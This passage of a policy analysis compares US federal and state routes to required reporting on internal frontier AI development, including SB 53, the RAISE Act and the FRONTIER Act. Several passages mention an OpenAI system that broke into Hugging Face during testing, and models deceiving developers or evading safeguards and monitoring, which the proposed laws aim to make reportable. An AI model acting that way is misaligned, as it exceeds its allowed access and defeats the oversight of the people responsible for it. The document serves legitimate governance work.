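Companies lack the published criteria, decision deadline and way to appeal that an ordinary licensing law would normally give them. Without these, it is hard to tell a security decision from a political one. The Center for American Progress imagines officials giving one political party early access to a model before an election, or holding back a model to help a competitor, though it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Just Security reported that some observers suspected the government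 had singled out Anthropic because of its dispute with the Pentagon. The request to OpenAI two weeks later makes that explanation less convincing but does not rule it out.

Tech Policy Press suggests a compromise in which officials keep the hacking tests classified but publish a general threshold, based on computing or abilities, so that developers know whether to expect a review. This would remove much of the guesswork with little harm to security, but it would not give companies a way to challenge the outcome.

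### Compared with the 2023 system

| | Quarterly reports proposed under the 2023 order | Voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409 | Export-control letter to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the government gets | Notice of large training runs and clusters; written answers on plans, security, model weights and red-team results | Access to the model, so that officials can test it themselves | Control over foreign access to the model, and a strong position in negotiations |
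| When | From up to six months before training | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Three days after release |
| From whom | Any covered US person above the thresholds | Developers of advanced closed models who take part | One company |
| Can a company refuse? | No | Yes, on paper | No |

Access to a model provides better evidence than a written report about it. The NSA can run the same test on every model it receives, whereas companies reporting to BIS would have chosen their own tests. A threshold based on abilities can also cover an efficient model that took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

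The framework's timing is better than the quarterly rule's at the end of development but much worse at the beginning. Suppose an invented company, Alder, finishes training on December 14 and releases its model on January 20. If Alder joined the framework and released the model to partners and the public on the same day, officials could start testing on December 21, about nine weeks before its test results were due under the quarterly rule. But under that rule, they would have learned of the cluster and the training run by the end of May, whereas under the framework they might not learn of either until December.

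The subjects are narrower too. The order's test covers cyber abilities, while the 2023 order also covered biological weapons and models that copy themselves. Anthropic's promise of early access extends to other areas relevant to national security, but other developers may have promised less. The order does not cover where companies build their clusters or who holds their model weights. A separate presidential memorandum of June 5 directs defense and intelligence agencies to help companies secure data centers and advanced AI, according to the Congressional Research Service, but such help does not replace regular reports on security.

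The framework's largest gap is models that a company uses only internally. The 30-day period is counted back from a planned release, so it doesn't apply to a model that a developer keeps for its own research. The framework also might not have covered the OpenAI system that broke into Hugging Face in July, since that system was still in testing. According to Coleman, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI announced five days later that its own system was responsible. The task force later called for incident reports, which address this gap only after an incident has happened.

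A company's freedom to refuse also differs in practice from what it is on paper. Under the quarterly rule, a developer that withheld an answer would have risked a court order and a small fine, but it could still have released its model. A developer that declines a review under the 2026 framework breaks no law, but BIS might respond with a letter that cuts it off from all its foreign customers, or from every customer if it cannot tell which ones are foreign. That threat gives companies a strong reason to cooperate on models they want to sell, but it does not give officials the right to ask about models they have never heard of.

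## Which laws could require lasting reports on internal AI development?

California already collects something like the quarterly reports that BIS proposed in 2024. Since January 1, 2026, its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large AI developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. New York has passed a similar law. Congress has passed nothing comparable, and its most developed bill would replace the state requirements with a federal one.

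### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. It covers developers of "frontier models", general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by counting each training stage separately. The heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

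Such a developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and must follow it. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The framework must cover the company's own use of its models, including the possibility that a model gets around human oversight.

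Every three months, the developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It may choose another reasonable schedule by informing the office in writing, and the law does not require the office's approval. A developer could probably switch to reporting twice a year easily.

A company that had done no assessments would have nothing to summarize. The red-teaming questions in the 2023 order had the same weakness. SB 53 largely avoids this problem, because a company that ignores its own framework for assessing internal risks breaks the law.

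But the summaries cover much less than BIS's questions. A developer does not have to tell California about planned training runs or new computing clusters, or say how much of its research is done by AI. Anthropic could have filed every summary due in 2026 without mentioning that Claude had come to lead a quarter of its research work, unless it thought the change made a catastrophe more likely. SB 53 also has the same 10^26 threshold as the BIS proposal, so it does not cover many capable models that developers now train with fewer operations. OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law after its own system broke into Hugging Face.

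SB 53 avoids the main dispute over section 705, which was whether the questions served national defense. A state has a general power to protect its residents, so it does not need to justify AI safety rules under an old federal law. California can also choose to share the summaries with the federal government, which would give federal officials some of this information without any new federal power.

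The effect of California's SB 53 depends largely on how the state uses it. The Office of Emergency Services mainly coordinates responses to disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, so it will need specialists to judge whether a summary is reassuring. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in implementing the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad.

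### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Like SB 53, it applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and it appears to require the same periodic summaries of internal risk.

New York's law is stricter than California's in some ways. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, while California generally allows 15 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The reports will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which already examines banks and insurers and so has experience supervising companies that are reluctant to disclose information.

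New York's law adds little work for a large developer if New York and California accept the same summary. It is mainly useful as a backup, because the developer would still have to report to New York if California repealed SB 53 or stopped enforcing it.

### Could Washington override the state laws?

A president cannot repeal a state law, but Congress can override (preempt) one. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz tried to add a moratorium on state AI laws to a large budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That November, House Republican leaders considered using the annual defense bill instead, according to the Center for American Progress. That attempt also failed.

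Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 on a national policy framework for AI. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. He also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules. The commission regulates telecommunications, and its power over AI developers would be at least as open to dispute as BIS's was.

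A court challenge to SB 53 would face obstacles too. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on the treatment of pigs, although most of the affected pork came from other states. A burden on out-of-state companies is therefore not enough by itself to defeat a state law. The confidential summaries also look safer from a free speech challenge than the frameworks companies must publish.

The larger threat to state laws is an act of Congress that preempts them. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, argues that preemption will need a bipartisan compromise even with all three branches of the federal government involved. That compromise is likely to include some federal reporting in exchange. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a "reverse federalism", in which Congress would copy recent state laws into federal law and then override the states, according to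 the Institute for Security and Technology (2026).

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act in June 2026. Only the first title of the 269-page draft dealt with frontier models. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), it would have required developers to disclose information about those models and obtain a form of outside audit. The House Democratic Commission on AI publicly opposed the draft within hours.

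Like SB 53, the draft had a $500 million revenue threshold and addressed internal use. But its list of reportable incidents left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes. The draft would also have overridden state laws for three years, according to a CQ-Roll Call story carried by ArcaMax.

On July 23, the sponsors introduced a separate bill on frontier models, developed as part of the same project, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). They restored the missing kind of incident. The full draft does not appear to have become its own bill.

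The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains the closest federal equivalent to the reports BIS proposed. At least every three months, a large developer would send the Commerce Department a summary of an assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use of its frontier models. A developer could propose a different schedule, but the official in charge would have to agree to it, which California does not require.

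The bill would add two requirements that neither SB 53 nor the BIS proposal has. A large developer could not develop or operate a frontier model without filing an annual statement that names its main owners, so the government would no longer have to find out for itself which companies to question. The very largest developers would also have to hire a government-licensed "independent verification organization". This organization would have access to their records, staff and systems, and would report to the department at least every six months, including on internal use, so officials could check the companies' own answers.

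The definitions are weaker, because a large developer must have earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. A laboratory that had raised billions from investors but sold nothing and used its models only for its own research would be exempt.

The operations threshold is a more serious problem because the Commerce Department could raise it but not lower it. It is again 10^26 (the text on Trahan's website has 10 times 26, evidently a typo). If developers keep needing fewer operations to build capable models, the bill would cover less of the frontier every year, and only Congress could correct this.

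Neither the FRONTIER Act nor its ban on state laws has a sunset clause. Section 9 would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a sponsor, names California's SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of laws Section 9 targets, though California could argue that its existing obligations are not new.

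The timing could also leave states unable, for several months, to demand reports that the federal government had not yet begun to collect. Section 9 has no delayed start, but the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set up the channel for the quarterly summaries, and developers would have a year to publish their frameworks.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that in August one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee vote in September and new language on containing models after the Hugging Face incident. The committee does not appear to have voted. If the bill is not enacted before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will die and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

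Other members have narrower proposals. A Senate measure would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). Under a bill described in *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act* (Office of Rep. Nathaniel Moran), developers would report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Secretary of Commerce. Incident reports are useful for showing what has gone wrong, but quarterly reports can also show a steady change that nobody would call an incident.

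### A plan for reports on how AI builds AI

In August, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the advocacy group whose disclosure proposal DiMolfetta covered in October, set out terms for such reports in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026). It is the only one of these proposals designed around the automation of AI research. It is modeled partly on the rules for public companies, which file financial reports every quarter and announce major events between reports.

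Each developer would report quarterly on the automation of its research and development. If automation changed materially between reports, the developer would have to tell the government within four business days of discovering the change. Congress would set four broad categories of disclosure, and a regulator would decide the details, including how to measure each item.

ARI wants the reports to be based on figures that an outsider can check, such as the share of computing power devoted to autonomous work. A company's own estimates, such as how many hours of human research its AI systems replaced, would only supplement these figures. The company would also report what share of the AI's work people had reviewed, whether reviewers had enough time and information to judge the results, and whether they could intervene before the company used them.

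Under these rules, the rise in Claude's share of Anthropic's research work would very likely have triggered a special report well before the company published its figure in September 2026. The government could also have compared Anthropic with its competitors. But the proposed measure depends heavily on whether an experiment designed by an AI agent counts as autonomous work, because designing it takes little computing power while running it may take a great deal. The reported share could be very high if such experiments count, and tiny if they don't, even in a company where AI designs almost everything. The regulator would have to decide whether they count before the first report.

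ARI would cover developers that have begun training a model using at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. This threshold has the same weakness as the others, but the regulator would have to review the number on a fixed cycle and eventually move to a definition based on abilities. States could still set stricter rules. The system would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it, a long time compared with the Defense Production Act's recent extensions.

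The idea has some wider support. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends that Congress require transparency about how companies manage the risks of automated AI research. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* acknowledges early signs that AI is speeding up its own development. But ARI's plan is an advocacy document, and no member of Congress appears to have turned its proposal for quarterly reports into a bill.

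### Reporting as a condition of federal contracts or funding

The government can also ask for reports as a customer. It can set terms for what it buys without having the power to regulate an industry, and a company that dislikes the terms can decline the contract.

In October 2026 Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, proposed to do this for the military. Their Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act would give the Secretary of Defense 180 days to write reporting rules for companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, lists the main contents:

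- security policies and practices, and who has access to model weights and training;
- theft, sabotage or unauthorized access involving models or data;
- cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted on its own in worrying ways;
- a certification at least every 90 days that the information is still complete and accurate.

Companies would report national security incidents within 72 hours, and serious vulnerabilities or worrying model behavior within seven days of finding that the problem is material. These reports would cover security and model behavior in more detail than the quarterly summaries in SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act. The reporting requirement is still a proposal, and there is no sign that the Senate has voted on it.

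The bill's coverage depends on which developers sell to the Pentagon. In May 2026 the Defense Department announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, but excluded Anthropic after their dispute. Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million from 2025, so the bill might still cover it if an old contract counts. Otherwise, the bill would miss one of the most important frontier developers, even though it is meant to inform the military about what happens inside them. It would also miss any developer that gave up its Pentagon contract to avoid reporting.

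Contract terms work best for getting information about the product the government is buying. The Pentagon can easily justify asking about the security of a model that runs on its classified networks, but it would have more trouble justifying questions about a separate research model that the supplier will never sell.

ARI has proposed a broader version. Index.vn's *Americans for Responsible Innovation urges US to vet AI models* reports that the group wants the government to vet models before awarding contracts to companies that spend at least $100 million a year on computing for frontier training or earn at least $500 million a year from AI. A permanent office in the Commerce Department would enforce the requirements.

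Grants, loans and leases could carry reporting conditions too. In January 2025, Biden ordered agencies to lease federal land for AI data centers, with security conditions for the developers. Trump revoked that order in July. A president can easily drop a predecessor's conditions from new contracts or leases, but Congress can make conditions last by writing them into law, as the Banks-Gillibrand bill would.

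### What the November 2026 elections change

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) counts 256 House seats to the Republicans' 169 and 55 Senate seats to 44, with a few races undecided. The new Congress meets in January 2027.

This makes a law that only removes state rules less likely, but Democrats still cannot pass reporting requirements alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto them until his term ends in January 2029. Democrats also disagree among themselves. The Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026) describes two possible alliances. One would unite progressive Democrats and populist Republicans who want to restrain the large technology companies, and the other would unite members of both parties who want faster adoption of AI. The first alliance seems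 more likely to support detailed reports, and the second to accept them in exchange for a single national rule.

The outgoing Congress could still act before January. In October, some Democrats feared that Republicans would use these last weeks to pass a bill of their choice, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). The candidates included the FRONTIER Act and a reported bill by Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, which seemed a long way from agreement.

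The most immediate change would come from congressional investigations, which need no new law. WilmerHale expects the new majorities to use hearings, document requests and subpoenas, and to ask developers how they test and monitor their models. A committee could ask about internal AI research as early as January. But such requests would be a poor substitute for regular confidential reports, because they are occasional, they depend on who chairs the committee, and Congress is free to publish the answers.

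### How the legal vehicles compare

The table rates each option as a way to get regular reports on internal AI development. It assumes that Congress passes the bills and proposals as written.

| Legal vehicle | Clear authority | Survives a change of president | Reach into unreleased models | Penalties | Confidentiality | Speed of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Defense Production Act | Fair | Poor | Good | Weak | Good | Fast for a survey, slow for a rule |
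| Export controls | Doubtful | Poor | Poor | Strong | Good | Very fast |
| Voluntary agreements | Not needed | Poor | Limited | None | Fair | Fast |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Good | Good | Fair | Moderate | Good | Already passed |
| FRONTIER Act | Very good | Fair | Fair to good | Strong | Fair | Slow |
| ARI plan | Very good | Fair | Very good | Not specified | Good | Slow |
| Defense contract bill | Good | Fair | Limited | Mainly loss of business | Not clear | Slow |

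A federal statute written for AI would be the clearest legal basis for lasting reports, because a court would not have to ask whether Congress had AI in mind. The state laws come next, since Congress could still override them. The Defense Production Act gives reasonable support for a survey, but whether it authorizes permanent reporting is open to dispute. Export law is a doubtful basis because it concerns transfers to foreigners, which most internal research does not involve.

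State laws best withstand a change of president because no president controls their enforcement. A federal statute is harder to undo than an executive order, but officials can weaken it without Congress repealing it. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required millions of companies to report their real owners to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted all domestic companies. The FRONTIER Act partly protects against this because state attorneys general could also sue developers. But they would first have to opt in under federal regulations, which an unwilling administration might never write.

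ARI's plan covers unreleased models most broadly, because it includes questions about research itself. The Defense Production Act also allows broad questions, although BIS's proposed threshold would have missed many models. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act all cover internal use, but only the catastrophic risks from models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Unlike the state laws, the FRONTIER Act would also have outside verifiers examine internal use at the largest developers. The voluntary reviews focus on models close to release. An export letter can restrict an unreleased model only if officials already know it exists.

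**Penalties.** The maximum fine under the Defense Production Act is $10,000, though a willful refusal can also lead to prison. Violating the FRONTIER Act would cost up to $1 million a day, so submitting a summary 90 days late could cost $90 million. SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation, which a company with $5 billion in annual revenue earns in less than two hours. The penalty could still matter to a company that does not want the state to accuse it publicly of hiding risks.

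Section 705 and SB 53 both protect reports from public records requests, and export law has its own confidentiality rule. The FRONTIER Act expressly exempts the outside verifiers' reports from freedom of information requests but not the quarterly summaries, which would have to rely on the general exemption for trade secrets and confidential business information. The act would limit access within the department to staff who need the information, but any state attorney general who opted in could also receive the summaries. That helps enforcement but creates many more places from which a report could leak. Participants in the voluntary framework depend on nondisclosure terms. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers.

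Legislation is usually slower than executive action. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic its export letter three days after a release, BIS needed 88 days for its survey, and the White House finished its voluntary framework about two months after the June order. California is a partial exception. State senator Scott Wiener added the reporting duties to SB 53 in July 2025, and Newsom signed it less than three months later. But Wiener had spent much of 2024 on a stricter bill that Newsom vetoed, so the preparation took much longer than those dates suggest.

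### Is a statute too slow, or an executive order too fragile?

One argument against waiting for a statute is that AI development is changing quickly. Claude's role in Anthropic's research changed sharply within six months, while the FRONTIER Act spent more than four months in committee. In *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026), the Center for American Progress considers the danger from automated AI research urgent enough to justify a special committee of both chambers. Even after a law passes, reporting can take years to begin. The Treasury began collecting reports under the Corporate Transparency Act three years after Congress passed it.

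A statute can also make a mistake hard to correct. If Congress had passed the FRONTIER Act in July, the Commerce Department could not lower the Act's threshold, which already looks too high. If an executive order set the threshold instead, a president could change it in a day.

Regular reports become more useful the longer they continue, which is an argument against relying on an executive order that a later president can revoke. Three years of figures on automated research from every leading developer would show whether progress was speeding up, while one quarter's figure would mean little. The 2023 order lasted 448 days and produced one known round of answers. Developers also have little reason to build proper measurement systems if they expect the next president to cancel the requirement.

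For quarterly reports, fragility seems a more serious problem than rigidity. Congress can make a statute less rigid by setting its purpose and the basic duty in law while letting a regulator raise or lower the thresholds, roughly as ARI proposes. The Defense Production Act shows that a law from 1950 can be flexible enough for BIS to apply it to AI. But the Act's breadth also caused much of the legal doubt, so a new law should name AI development explicitly.

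An executive order or a survey is still useful for testing questions while Congress debates. The state laws can also provide some information during that time, which is a good reason not to override them too early. If Congress chooses a single national system, it could let California and New York keep collecting their summaries until the first federal reports arrive.
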